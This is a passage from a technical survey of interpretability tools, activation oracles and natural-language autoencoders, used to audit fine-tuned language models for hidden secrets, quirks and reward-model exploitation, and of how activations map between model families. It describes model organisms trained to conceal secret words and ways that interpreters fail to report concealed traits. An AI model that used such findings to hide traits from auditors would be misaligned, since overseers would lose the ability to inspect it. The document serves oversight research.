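Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B and got higher grades. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 3.55, a newly trained oracle 3.18 and an NLA 2.67. An agent that could only chat with the two models averaged 1.80. The order varied between models, with the oracle best on financial advice and the NLA ahead of the oracle on medical advice. The style of the NLA's descriptions seems to have lowered its grades. They usually open with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog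 article, and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, and the agent reading them mistook the recurring label for the main finding.

The same researchers gave NLAs the activation differences between Taboo models and their ancestors, using only prompts unrelated to the secret. For most secret words, the descriptions named the word much more often for the model with that secret than for the others. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which appeared in the descriptions for almost every model. The most informative positions were in the standard system prompt and the chat-template tokens around it, which come before the user's message, so their activations don't depend on what the user writes. An auditor could therefore find the secret without designing a prompt or having the model generate any tokens.

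Raw activations are less reliable when the prompt is neutral. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues gave oracles raw activations from Taboo models processing unrelated prompts, and no oracle recovered any of the secret words. They had more success with other traits in their main experiment. So raw activations seem to work best when the prompt makes the model use what it has learned, while an activation difference can reveal a change that is always present. No one has compared the two inputs on the same secrets with the same interpreter, so this rule is tentative.

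Interpreters rescale their input, so where fine-tuning barely changed an activation, the difference between the two models' activations is mostly noise scaled up to full strength. The interpreter will probably describe it anyway. Differences also lack the component shared by all the inputs the interpreter was trained on.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether NLAs can handle arithmetic on activations by using word analogies, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the right answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. This result is encouraging, but reading a difference between models is harder because subtracting one vector from another removes their common component, whereas the analogies keep one copy of it.

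The researchers also trained the NLA on differences by continuing its reinforcement learning on the word analogies and on differences from six Taboo models, with a bonus for descriptions that contained the right word. On seven Taboo models not used in training, the Qwen2.5-7B NLA then named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%. It rarely named another Taboo model's word, so it hadn't just learned to list nouns. The same training raised the rate for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

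### How far fine-tuning can move the activations

A model that has learned one secret word is still very close to its ancestor. Karvonen and colleagues note that their test models differ from the original in only a few behaviours, whereas training a raw model into a commercial assistant changes far more. No one seems to have published measurements of one interpreter's accuracy across successive checkpoints of a single training run, which would help show how accuracy falls as training continues.

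The closest evidence comes from Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who compared different fine-tuned models instead of different stages of one. They define the activation shift as

$$\text{ActShift} = \frac{\text{MSE}\big(h_p(x;\theta_{\text{new}}),\,h_p(x;\theta_{\text{orig}})\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

The numerator is the mean squared error between the two models' activations at the same position, after scaling both to the same length. The denominator $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing at that position, and a shift of 1 means it changed the activation about as much as activations on unrelated prompts typically differ.

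The table gives the median shift and the mean change in FVE for 20 Taboo versions of each of four models, measured on ten neutral prompts and ten prompts about the secret. The FVEs within a family all use the original model's mean and variance, so they are comparable.

| Original model | Shift, neutral prompts | Shift, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, Taboo prompts |
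|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The activations moved three to five times as far on prompts about the secret as on neutral ones. A check that uses only neutral text will therefore understate the problem on the inputs an auditor cares about most. For Llama, such a check would have measured a loss of 0.075, but the loss on prompts about the secret was four times as large.

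The size of the shift alone doesn't predict how much FVE is lost. Gemma-3-27B had a large shift on Taboo prompts but lost little FVE. Llama lost 0.28 of FVE per unit of shift, while no other model lost more than 0.10 per unit, so its NLA seems to be more sensitive to shift, in addition to facing a larger one. But Llama's FVE started higher than the others', and even after the loss it was about as high as the Qwen NLA's on its own model.

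Among other versions of Qwen2.5-7B, light training for a more human conversational tone did not significantly change the FVE, and neither did training on bad advice. The NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of tokens of extra pretraining. The interpreter therefore stops working somewhere between a brief LoRA fine-tune and pretraining on that scale, a range that includes most of the updates developers release.

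A newly learned secret is only a small part of what an activation holds, so an interpreter could omit the secret from its descriptions while its FVE barely changed. A secret can also stay readable when reconstruction gets worse. An unchanged verbalizer could name the secret words of Taboo versions of Llama, where reconstruction worsens most.

### Interpreters trained on a model that already has the trait

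In all of the oracle tests described so far, the oracle was trained on a model that lacked the trait the researchers wanted to find. Researchers make a model organism by adding a trait to an ordinary model, so they always have a clean ancestor to train on, but auditors may not. The post accompanying *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* points out that someone who suspects a model of hiding something might well train an oracle on that same model.

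Fornasiere and colleagues tested what happens then, using two families of models based on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. One family shows a preference for Italian food and the other a fixation on military submarines. Each family has seven models that show the trait equally often but were trained to do so in different ways. The training varied in its objective, in whether it took place during or after the original post-training, and in whether the data for the trait was undiluted or mixed with other data.

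The researchers trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on an ordinary OLMo checkpoint with neither trait. They then used all three to read every model in both families. The prompts had nothing to do with food or submarines, and the activations came from layers 7 and 14. Each oracle received either the raw activations or the difference left after subtracting the activations of the model it was trained on. A language model then guessed the trait from the oracles' answers, and another judged whether the guess was correct.

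The oracle trained on an Italian-food model rarely led to the right answer for other Italian-food models, while the oracle trained on a submarine model detected the food preference about as well as the one trained on the ordinary checkpoint. The pattern was reversed for the submarine models. Each oracle therefore had trouble with the trait of the model it was trained on, but training on a model with an unusual trait had not made the oracles worse in general.

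The oracle itself must be part of the problem, because the same failure appeared with raw activations, where nothing is subtracted. In the difference condition, the failure also has a simpler explanation. When both models prefer Italian food, subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes some of the evidence.

Fornasiere and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B models trained to play Taboo, with a separate oracle for each secret word. They used raw activations from prompts that demanded the word or asked for a hint. Each oracle did much worse on the model it was trained on than an oracle trained on ordinary Gemma did. It also tended to do somewhat worse on models with other secret words.

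Their explanation starts by splitting an activation of an ordinary model into two parts:

$$h(x) = m + t(x)$$

The mean $m$ is the same for every text, and $t(x)$ depends on the topic of text $x$. Every training question is about the text, so the right answer depends on $t(x)$ and never on $m$. The oracle learns to ignore $m$, because letting it influence an answer could only cause mistakes. A model with a food preference has a third part:

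$$h(x) = m + q(x) + t(x)$$

The quirk component $q(x)$ represents Italian food. It is stronger when the text is about eating, but it is present to some extent throughout the training data, and no correct answer ever refers to it. An oracle trained on this model therefore learns to ignore $q(x)$ as well. An oracle trained on an ordinary model hasn't learned to ignore $q(x)$, because $q(x)$ was absent from its training data, so it can report $q(x)$ when a fine-tuned model's activations contain it.

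This explains why the submarine oracle could detect the food preference. It also fits the weaker performance on other Taboo words, since all Taboo models keep a secret. But it is hard to reconcile with the differences within a family. Fornasiere and colleagues believe that the seven members differ substantially internally, because other interpretability methods succeed on some and fail on others. If the food preference occupied a different direction in each member, an oracle that had learned to ignore one direction should still have detected the preference in the others. Either the members are more alike than they seem, or the oracle had learned to avoid the answer itself.

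Bersia and Gaintseva found evidence for the second possibility in a separate study. For models trained only on Taboo data and willing to give hints, an oracle trained on ordinary Qwen3-8B named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Models that refused to discuss the secret were harder for every oracle, and the gap was smaller. A simple classifier could still recover the secret word from the failed oracles' own activations, so these oracles had received the information but didn't report it. Other answers overtook the word in the oracle's middle-to-late layers, where it prepares its answer.

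The Taboo results have another possible explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues built each oracle on top of a Taboo model trained never to say its secret word, and the oracle may have inherited that training. Inheritance can't easily explain the OLMo results, because those models weren't trained to conceal their interests. An oracle that had inherited an interest in Italian food should, if anything, mention it too often.

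It is uncertain how far these findings extend. The models have only one to nine billion parameters, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe their experiment as a worst case because the models used to train the oracles fully expressed the trait. A real trait may develop gradually, and they leave open whether an oracle trained on an early checkpoint, where the trait was faint, would still detect it later. They offer the decomposition as an intuition, not a precise account.

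The source of the oracle's training text may also matter. In the original recipe, the text comes from outside the model, so a food preference never appears in the answers. Bauer and colleagues instead train on text that the model wrote itself. Some correct answers might then mention Italian food, which would make the oracle less likely to learn to ignore it.

NLAs may also be less prone to the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from the version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit reward-model biases, and it still reported the hidden trait, sometimes naming the fictional Oxford study even when the prompt was generic. The training objective may explain this. An oracle gets no reward for mentioning a component that is irrelevant to every question, but an NLA has to reconstruct the whole activation, so describing that component helps if it varies between texts. If the component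 is always the same, the reconstructor can learn to add it even if the description omits it. An NLA could therefore report a trait that becomes active at certain moments but miss one that is always equally strong. This is a conjecture based on the loss function, and a single audit of one model can't confirm it.

### Choosing an ancestor and deciding when to retrain

Developers have to choose a checkpoint for an interpreter long before they know what an audit will look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that Anthropic's NLAs for its frontier models typically start from either the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) but before reinforcement learning, or an early snapshot from reinforcement learning. They report, without giving scores, that these NLAs also appear to work on the earlier pretrained model and on "forks", versions that branch off from the same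 training run. If the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 followed the usual practice, its published error rates already include some effect of transfer, because the team used it on later versions of the model.

Such a checkpoint is a sensible compromise because it is close enough to the finished model for most directions to keep their meaning, yet it comes before most of the reinforcement learning, so the interpreter will not have been trained on habits that arise there. An interpreter from the pretrained model would be safer against habits learned during supervised fine-tuning, but the shift between that model and the finished one is larger. No choice of checkpoint helps with a trait that develops gradually during pretraining, because no earlier model is both free of the trait and similar enough to be useful.

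The model to subtract need not be the one the interpreter was trained on. Fornasiere and colleagues always subtracted the model on which they had trained the oracle, but an auditor could keep using an interpreter trained on an early checkpoint and subtract the version from just before the training stage under suspicion. That would give the smallest difference that still contains the suspected change.

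Researchers can check whether an old interpreter is still good enough by measuring the activation shift and the FVE on the new version, using prompts that bring out whatever the latest training was meant to change. They should also run a specific test, such as fine-tuning both the old and the new version to hide the same word and checking whether the interpreter names it equally often. If the interpreter does much worse on the new version, or if the new version has had heavy continued pretraining, as Qwen2.5-Coder did, they need to retrain the interpreter.

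The old interpreter is worth keeping even after a new one is trained on the fine-tuned version. The new interpreter will fit that version's activations better, but it may have learned to ignore the very traits the version acquired, which the old one may still report. Training an oracle takes little enough compute that keeping both is practical. If only the old interpreter reports a trait, it may be making a mistake on unfamiliar input, or the new one may have learned to leave the trait out. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that future studies also report how well an oracle performs when it is trained on the exact model under study, which would show how often oracles learn to leave traits out.

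## Testing whether two separately trained models can be connected

Before building an interface for a separately trained model, researchers can check whether the model is similar enough to the original for a simple conversion to work. They run both models on the same text and test whether a linear map can predict one model's activations from the other's. *One Adapter Pair per Model* used this kind of check, which it calls a compatibility screen, to choose models for a shared interface. It accepted four candidates and rejected five.

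### Pairing the activations

The first step is to choose a layer in each model. An NLA reads only one layer, so that is usually the layer to use in the original model. For the new model, the same relative depth is a reasonable starting point. The screen compared models at half depth, which is layer 14 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. An auditor whose NLA reads layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B would do better to run the screen at that layer rather than at half depth, with Qwen2.5-7B as the reference.

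The exact depth probably matters little within the middle of the network. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tried seven depths in each of five models. The most similar layers ranged from three eighths of the way up in Llama to three quarters in Qwen, but using the layer five eighths of the way up in every model worked at least as well as choosing a separate layer for each.

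The second step is to find matched positions, which are places in a text where both models have read the same characters. Suppose one tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and another splits it into "unbeliev" and "able". After one token, the first model has read two characters and the second has read eight, so their activations come from different inputs. The only matched position in this word is at its end.

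For the screen, researchers sampled points in the raw text and kept those where a token ended in every source model's tokenizer. They then took each model's activation at the token ending there. This excluded few points, at least for the models that joined the interface. When all but one of the main models had a token ending at the same point, the remaining model did too at least 99.8% of the time.

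Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, used a looser rule. They paired each token with the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later. This keeps every token, but the second model may have read more of the text. In the example above, the rule pairs "un" with "unbeliev", so the first model has seen only a prefix while the second has seen almost the whole word. The more two tokenizers differ, the more pairs have this problem.

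### Fitting and scoring a linear map

The third step is to normalize the activations. Some coordinates have much larger values than others, and without normalization they would dominate both the fit and the score. The screen converts each coordinate to a z-score:

$$u = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate in that model, and the division is elementwise. After this step, every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

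Next comes ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. Let each row of $X$ be a normalized activation from the new model, and let the same row of $Y$ be the original model's activation at the matched position. The map $W$ that minimizes $\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ is

$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The screen used 40,000 matched positions and a penalty of $\lambda=100$. In its standard form, this penalty shrinks the map's response to a direction of average variance by just about a quarter of one percent. It has a large effect only on directions in which the activations barely vary.

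The last step is to score the map on new text. The retrieval score, R@1, measures how often the predicted activation is closer to the right target than to any other:

$$\text{R@1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[i=\arg\max_j\cos(x_iW,\,y_j)\right]$$

The screen used $K=4{,}096$ held-out positions, so random guessing would give an R@1 of about 0.02%. The acceptance threshold was 50%. The screen also measured the FVE of the predictions in both directions. The test positions should come from documents that the fit didn't use, because neighbouring positions in one document have similar activations and would make the map look better than it is.

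### Which models passed

All of the results below use Llama-3.2-3B as the reference.

| Candidate | R@1 | FVE, Llama to candidate | FVE, candidate to Llama | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.408 | 0.356 | Accepted |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.373 | 0.373 | Accepted |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.345 | 0.444 | Accepted |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.400 | 0.380 | Accepted |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.060 | −0.102 | Rejected |
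| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.044 | −0.052 | Rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.180 | −0.030 | Rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.100 | −0.040 | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.300 | −1.334 | Rejected |

No candidate scored near the 50% threshold, so its exact value did not affect which models were accepted. The accepted models achieved near-perfect retrieval even though they come from four developers and range from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The rejected models still beat chance. Yi's 4.7% is nearly 200 times the rate of random guessing, so its activations have something in common with Llama's, but far too little for a linear map to identify the text reliably.

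Even for the accepted models, the map explained only about 35% to 44% of the variance. Retrieval can still succeed because the prediction only has to be closer to the right activation than to the 4,095 wrong ones. When a well-fitted linear map explains 40% of the variance, the cosine between the prediction and the true activation is typically about $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63. The cosine with an unrelated activation is usually close to 0, because random vectors with many independent coordinates are nearly at right angles. Even if activations varied along only 100 independent directions, the best of 4,095 unrelated candidates would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.35. Real texts share topics and words, which narrows the margin in practice, but evidently not enough to prevent retrieval.

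A high R@1 is therefore a fairly weak result for an auditor. The topic and the last few words might be enough to tell most positions apart. The map misses more than half of the variance, which could include whatever is specific to the new model.

There was still good reason to prefer R@1 for deciding which models to accept. FVE depended more on which model served as the reference, and two models crossed a fixed FVE threshold even though they later joined the interface successfully. In the Llama-to-candidate column, Apertus's FVE of 0.300 was not far below OLMo's 0.345, but their retrieval scores were at opposite extremes.

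The FVEs for Phi, Gemma, Mistral and Yi, between −0.03 and −0.10, are close to what one would expect from almost no linear relationship. A regression with 4,096 inputs and 40,000 examples fits some of the noise, so it should score about −0.11 on new text if the inputs and targets are completely unrelated. Apertus's −1.334 is much too low for this explanation.

### Whether language models converge

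These rejections are surprising given the claim that independently trained models learn similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge toward a shared structure as they scale. They had found that more capable vision models were more alike, and that vision models and language models were becoming more alike. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2026, correcting for the effects of model width and of selecting the best-matching layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) reports that, after these corrections, the trend with scale largely disappeared for overall similarity but persisted for which inputs are near neighbours. Even a trend toward convergence wouldn't guarantee that two particular models are already similar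 enough to connect.

Wu and Khosla measured how similar 16 language models are, including GPT-2 variants and recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each model, they computed the distance between every pair of sentences, then correlated the rankings of those distances between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all sentence pairs, but fell to about 0.10 when they compared only the closest neighbours, about 0.5% of the sentences. So two models might both place a recipe far from a legal contract but differ in which of two other recipes they place closer to it.

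Some of that drop would occur even if the models agreed equally well at every scale, because correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range of values. Wu and Khosla also found no drop when they selected related sentences by meaning instead of by distance. The correlation was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning but different wording, compared with 0.48 for a varied sample. It was lowest, at 0.33, among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content.

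These results are compatible with 99% retrieval. Wu and Khosla's main method compares raw distances without fitting a map, so a few high-variance directions can dominate the comparison, whereas ridge regression can learn to give them less weight. They also averaged over all the tokens in a sentence and used the second-to-last layer, while the screen used single tokens from a middle layer. Their findings still give reason to doubt that broad similarity extends to the fine distinctions that an interpreter's specific claims depend on.

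Kim and Han, who also worked on the screen, tested a coarser kind of similarity. They ran five models on 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, and described any direction in a model's activation space by its cosine similarity with each anchor's activation. Each direction therefore has 300 coordinates, one per anchor, whatever the model's width. They then computed a direction for each of ten properties, such as refusal or sentiment, by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set.

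For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 across models. Gemma's average cosine with those four was only 0.19, and it was slightly negative for factual questions and for science. These averages may somewhat overstate the similarity, since Kim and Han chose the layers that made the directions most similar. Many of the directions also come from comparing two different datasets, so a direction for "math" may partly represent the format of the math problems.

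But they also showed that a direction built from the other models affects Mistral's behaviour. They reconstructed a refusal direction for Mistral using only its activations on the anchors, and added it to the residual stream. Moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised the refusal rate from 64% to 86%, compared with 58% to 89% for Mistral's own refusal direction and 79% to 82% for a random one. Mistral therefore seems to have quite a lot in common with the other models, so its 2.6% on the screen is hard to explain as a complete difference in representation.

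Gorbett and Jana were more pessimistic about middle layers, concluding that compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers. They first used linear maps to connect text embeddings, vectors that summarize a whole text, from different systems, including Google's and OpenAI's. A classifier trained on one system's embeddings lost at most six percentage points of accuracy when it used another's after mapping. Next they mapped one chat model's final activations into another's space and generated text from them with the second model's output head, the part that turns activations into word probabilities. This worked for some pairs of models and failed for others. When they repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at a quarter, half and three quarters of the models' depth, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 0%.

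That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. An output head expects final-layer activations, so it would probably produce nonsense from its own model's middle layers too. Gorbett and Jana report that the middle-layer maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision, but a linear map with a few thousand inputs can't normally fit 1.55 million pairs exactly, so this figure must refer to how accurately they solved the regression equations. The screen tests middle layers more directly, and it showed a close match between smaller Qwen and Llama models at half depth.

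A small independent study of models with one to three billion parameters also found little similarity between families. On a measure where 1 means the same geometry and 0 means none in common, pairs from different families averaged 0.05 to 0.11 across layers, while two sizes of Llama averaged 0.61. The researcher fitted linear maps for only one pair from different families, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. A classifier transferred using these maps identified sports articles about 71% of the time but did no better than chance on sentiment. Gemma also did badly in the screen and in Kim and Han's study, so these results may reflect Gemma more than language models in general.

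### Why a model might fail the screen

If the rejected models only represented text somewhat differently from Llama, at least a few scores would probably fall between 4.7% and 98.6%. The gap looks more like the result of something that is either present or absent, possibly in how the researchers recorded or paired the activations.

Replacing Llama with Qwen as the reference did not change which models were accepted or rejected, so the failures aren't due to a peculiarity of Llama. But Llama and Qwen match each other closely, so this is a limited check of whether the choice of reference matters. Comparing the rejected models with one another would reveal more. If Mistral matched Yi, for example, the accepted and rejected groups might each have their own common structure.

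Tokenization is a plausible cause that they didn't test. They report how often token boundaries coincide only for models that joined the interface. Gemma, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5 all use SentencePiece-style tokenizers, which mark spaces differently from the tokenizers of the accepted models. A small error in converting their tokens to character positions could pair the wrong activations throughout. Gorbett and Jana found that, across 23 pairs of larger models, the share of tokens that coincided had a correlation of 0.90 with the quality of the generated text. Gemma's pairs had both low overlap and poor text. However, Gorbett and Jana's method depends on tokenization in two additional ways, through the looser matching rule and the output head's vocabulary.

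Apertus needs a different explanation. It had the lowest score on the screen, but Gorbett and Jana got coherent text by mapping Mistral-Nemo's final activations into Apertus's space. The cause might be outlier dimensions, which are a few coordinates in some models that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous. Z-scores can't fully correct for them, because the rare extreme values inflate the standard deviation. An extreme value in the new model's activation could then produce a huge prediction error, which would explain why the FVE was −1.334 from Apertus to Llama but 0.300 in the other direction. Outliers wouldn't explain an R@1 of 0.1% as easily, since most test positions should have no extreme value.

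A missing start token could cause a more general failure. Some models, including Gemma, expect this special token at the beginning of every text and can behave abnormally without it, so recording code that omits it can affect every activation. Kim and Han used each model's own chat template, which normally supplies the token. Mistral matched the other models well but Gemma still didn't, so a missing start token is unlikely to fully explain Gemma's poor match. Outlier dimensions could also have distorted Gemma's cosines, because Kim and Han didn't standardize each coordinate separately.

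Layer choice seems less likely to explain such low scores. The screen's researchers don't report trying other layers for the rejected models, but Kim and Han's results changed only gradually with depth. Average accuracy across all five models at identifying which of the ten properties a prompt belonged to rose from 68% at half depth to 74% at five eighths. A better layer might help a borderline model, but probably wouldn't raise R@1 from 1% to 99%.

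There may also be a real difference between model families. Gemma is the most likely to differ, because it did poorly in studies that used different checkpoints, layers and ways of comparing activations. The evidence conflicts for Mistral and Phi, although Kim and Han used Phi-4, which is much larger than Phi-3.5-mini.

If a new model fails the screen, the researcher should first print the text each model has processed at a sample of matched positions and confirm that it is the same. The researcher should then run the model with and without its start token, look for extreme values, and try several layers. If the score stays low, a linear interface is unlikely to work, but a nonlinear one might, since other researchers have trained nonlinear adapters that let an interpreter interpret activations from Gemma and Yi models.

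## Translating the new model's activations into the space the interpreter reads

If a separately trained model passes the screen, researchers can keep the interpreter unchanged and convert each of the new model's activations into one the original model might have produced on the same text. They can do this by fitting a single map between the two models or by connecting both to a space that many models share.

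### Maps between two models

The simplest conversion is an affine map, which multiplies the new model's activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$h_{\text{orig}}(x)\approx M\,h_{\text{new}}(x)+b$$

Researchers fit $M$ and $b$ on ordinary unlabeled text, usually with the same ridge regression used in the screen, so a model that passes the screen already has a basic interface. The constant $b$ also supplies the common component of the original model's activations, which has always been present in the interpreter's inputs.

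The constant $b$ cancels when an auditor interprets the difference between two activations, because $(Mh_1+b)-(Mh_2+b)=M(h_1-h_2)$. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) relies on this to transfer steering directions, vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It multiplies each direction by the matrix, without adding the constant, and rescales the result to length 1.

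In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to read one model's activations with another model. They gave Vicuna 13B a prompt containing three names, each followed by a short description, and then a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's activation with one that the smaller Vicuna 7B had produced at the end of a name, and Vicuna 13B then wrote a description. They did this for 200 well-known and 200 obscure subjects and scored the descriptions by their word overlap with Wikipedia's. Vicuna 13B generally described the smaller model's activations better than the smaller model did. In the Pythia family, the smaller model already wrote better descriptions than Vicuna 7B, and switching to the larger model helped less.

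The larger model may score higher on this test without getting more out of the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. When Vicuna 13B described its own activation for "Diana, Princess of Wales", it included her dates and her humanitarian work. The activation may have held only her identity, and the layers that processed it may have added the rest. With a larger model as the reader, some of the improvement may come from information about the subject stored in that model. This would mislead an auditor who wants to find out what information the smaller model contains.

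Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a pairwise map with a trained interpreter in *SAEVerbalizer*. The interpreter explains the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into many directions, few of which are active on any one text. They trained it on Gemma-3-27B, then fitted affine maps to that model from Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B, a quarter of the way up each model. On 1,000 features of the 4B model, the mapped explanations agreed with reference explanations 32.8% of the time, compared with 37.6% for an interpreter trained on the 4B model itself. For the 1B model, the mapped explanations did slightly better than those from its own interpreter (18.2% against 17.6%), and they were also ahead on two other sets of features. The 27B model writes much better explanations, which seems to have made up for any loss from the mapping.

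These results cover an easy case, because the three Gemma models share a tokenizer and every position matches. They also come from a single run of each configuration. The references are summaries of texts that activate each feature, so agreement with them doesn't establish that an explanation is true.

All of these maps are linear apart from the constant. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) gives a reason to keep them linear: a nonlinear map can bend different regions of the activation space differently, so a good fit might show only that the map was flexible enough to force a match.

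Each of these maps also pairs a single layer of one model with a single layer of the other. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) removes this restriction with a method that learns which layers correspond, and the correspondence can vary by input. The method is most useful for models from different families or with different depths. An NLA for layer 20 still needs a layer-20 activation, but such a map could construct one from several of the new model's layers.

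### Carrying labels to the new model

An auditor may only need to find a known concept in a new model, not to get a written description of each activation. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) finds such concepts by transferring labels from an interpreted model to an uninterpreted one. Its "Concept Atlas" is an SAE for Gemma-2-2B whose features all have descriptions already, such as chess terminology or dreams.

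They run both models on the same 500,000 sentences. To avoid matching tokens, they keep only the highest value that each coordinate reaches anywhere in a sentence. They then look for the matrix $T$ that best converts the atlas values $A_c$ into the new model's values $A_s$:

$$\min_T\;\lVert A_s-A_cT^\top\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad TT^\top=I$$

The constraint makes this an orthogonal Procrustes problem, so the map can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. To find where Llama represents dreams, an auditor marks the atlas features about dreams in a vector and passes it through the map, which gives a score for each of Llama's coordinates. The auditor can also use these scores as a steering direction.

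Puri and colleagues tested the method on 454 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that had reliable descriptions. For each neuron, they built a query from sentences about its concept and checked how high the neuron ranked. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always comes first, was 0.97. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.85 when fitted on 10,000 sentences but only 0.03 when fitted on all 500,000, so more text won't necessarily fix a bad pairwise map. One possible cause of the drop is that regression without a penalty can put very large weights on features that are rarely active, and these weights then dominate the ranking. A rotation can't produce such weights, and ridge regression discourages them.

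The transfer is less precise at recognising which sentences activate a feature. The researchers used one atlas feature at a time to rank sentences by the new model's activations, and compared the ranking with the sentences that activate that feature in the atlas. Average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets about 0.05.

Concepts from a Gemma model did transfer to Llama, Qwen and Mistral's Ministral-8B, even though Gemma-3-4B scored 1% on the screen. The two tests used different Gemma versions, and the atlas compares whole sentences while the screen compares single tokens. So a model that fails the screen may still be close enough for an auditor to find broad concepts in it. But the atlas can't replace an interpreter, because it only returns concepts that are already labeled and discards where each one appeared.

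### A shared space for many models

Pairwise maps become unwieldy as more models are added. Connecting five models to each other in both directions takes 20 maps, and connecting ten takes 90. The Universal Activation Bus, described in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead gives each model one encoder into a shared space and one decoder out of it, so ten models need ten encoder-decoder pairs.

Four models that did well on the screen, called source models, define the shared space: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. The researchers recorded activations at half depth for 1.42 million matched positions in about 118,000 documents, of which 84% were web text and the rest instructions, code and maths problems. The language models' own weights stay fixed throughout.

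Each activation first goes through a normalization with two parts. The z-scores from the screen put every coordinate on the same scale, but coordinates that tend to rise and fall together still produce some directions with much more variance than others. Whitening evens these out. If $V$ holds the directions along which the z-scored activations vary independently, and $\lambda$ their variances, the whitening matrix is

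$$W=V\,\text{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda+0.01\,\bar\lambda}}\right)V^\top$$

The average variance $\bar\lambda$ is 1, because every z-scored coordinate has variance 1. A direction with variance 4 therefore shrinks by half, and a direction with variance 0.04 grows about four and a half times. The added 0.01 keeps any direction from growing more than tenfold, because growth beyond that would mostly amplify noise. Without whitening, a few high-variance directions would dominate the training, and the interface could score well while ignoring the rest.

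The encoder $E_m$ and decoder $D_m$ for model $m$ are

$$E_m(h)=\Phi^{\text{in}}\big(A_m^{\text{enc}}N_m(h)\big),\qquad D_m(z)=N_m^{-1}\big(A_m^{\text{dec}}\Phi^{\text{out}}(z)\big)$$

$N_m$ is the normalization, and $A_m^{\text{enc}}$ and $A_m^{\text{dec}}$ are matrices specific to model $m$. $\Phi^{\text{in}}$ and $\Phi^{\text{out}}$ are small neural networks that every model uses. The shared vector $z$ has 3,072 entries. Translating from Llama to Qwen means applying Llama's encoder and then Qwen's decoder. The decoder's last step reverses the normalization with Qwen's statistics, so the result has Qwen's mean and scale.

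Because the shared networks are nonlinear, an auditor who wants to read the difference between two activations has to translate both and then subtract. With an affine map, the auditor could translate the difference directly.

### The three training losses

The first loss is self-reconstruction. It sends a model's activation into the shared space and back, and penalizes the distance from where it started:

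$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert N_m\big(D_m(E_m(h_m))\big)-N_m(h_m)\big\rVert^2$$

This loss alone would allow each model's activations to settle in a separate part of the shared space, where no other model's decoder could use them. Cross-reconstruction prevents this by decoding with a different model $n$ and comparing the result with $n$'s real activation on the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}=\mathbb{E}_{m\neq n}\,\big\lVert N_n\big(D_n(E_m(h_m))\big)-N_n(h_n)\big\rVert^2$$

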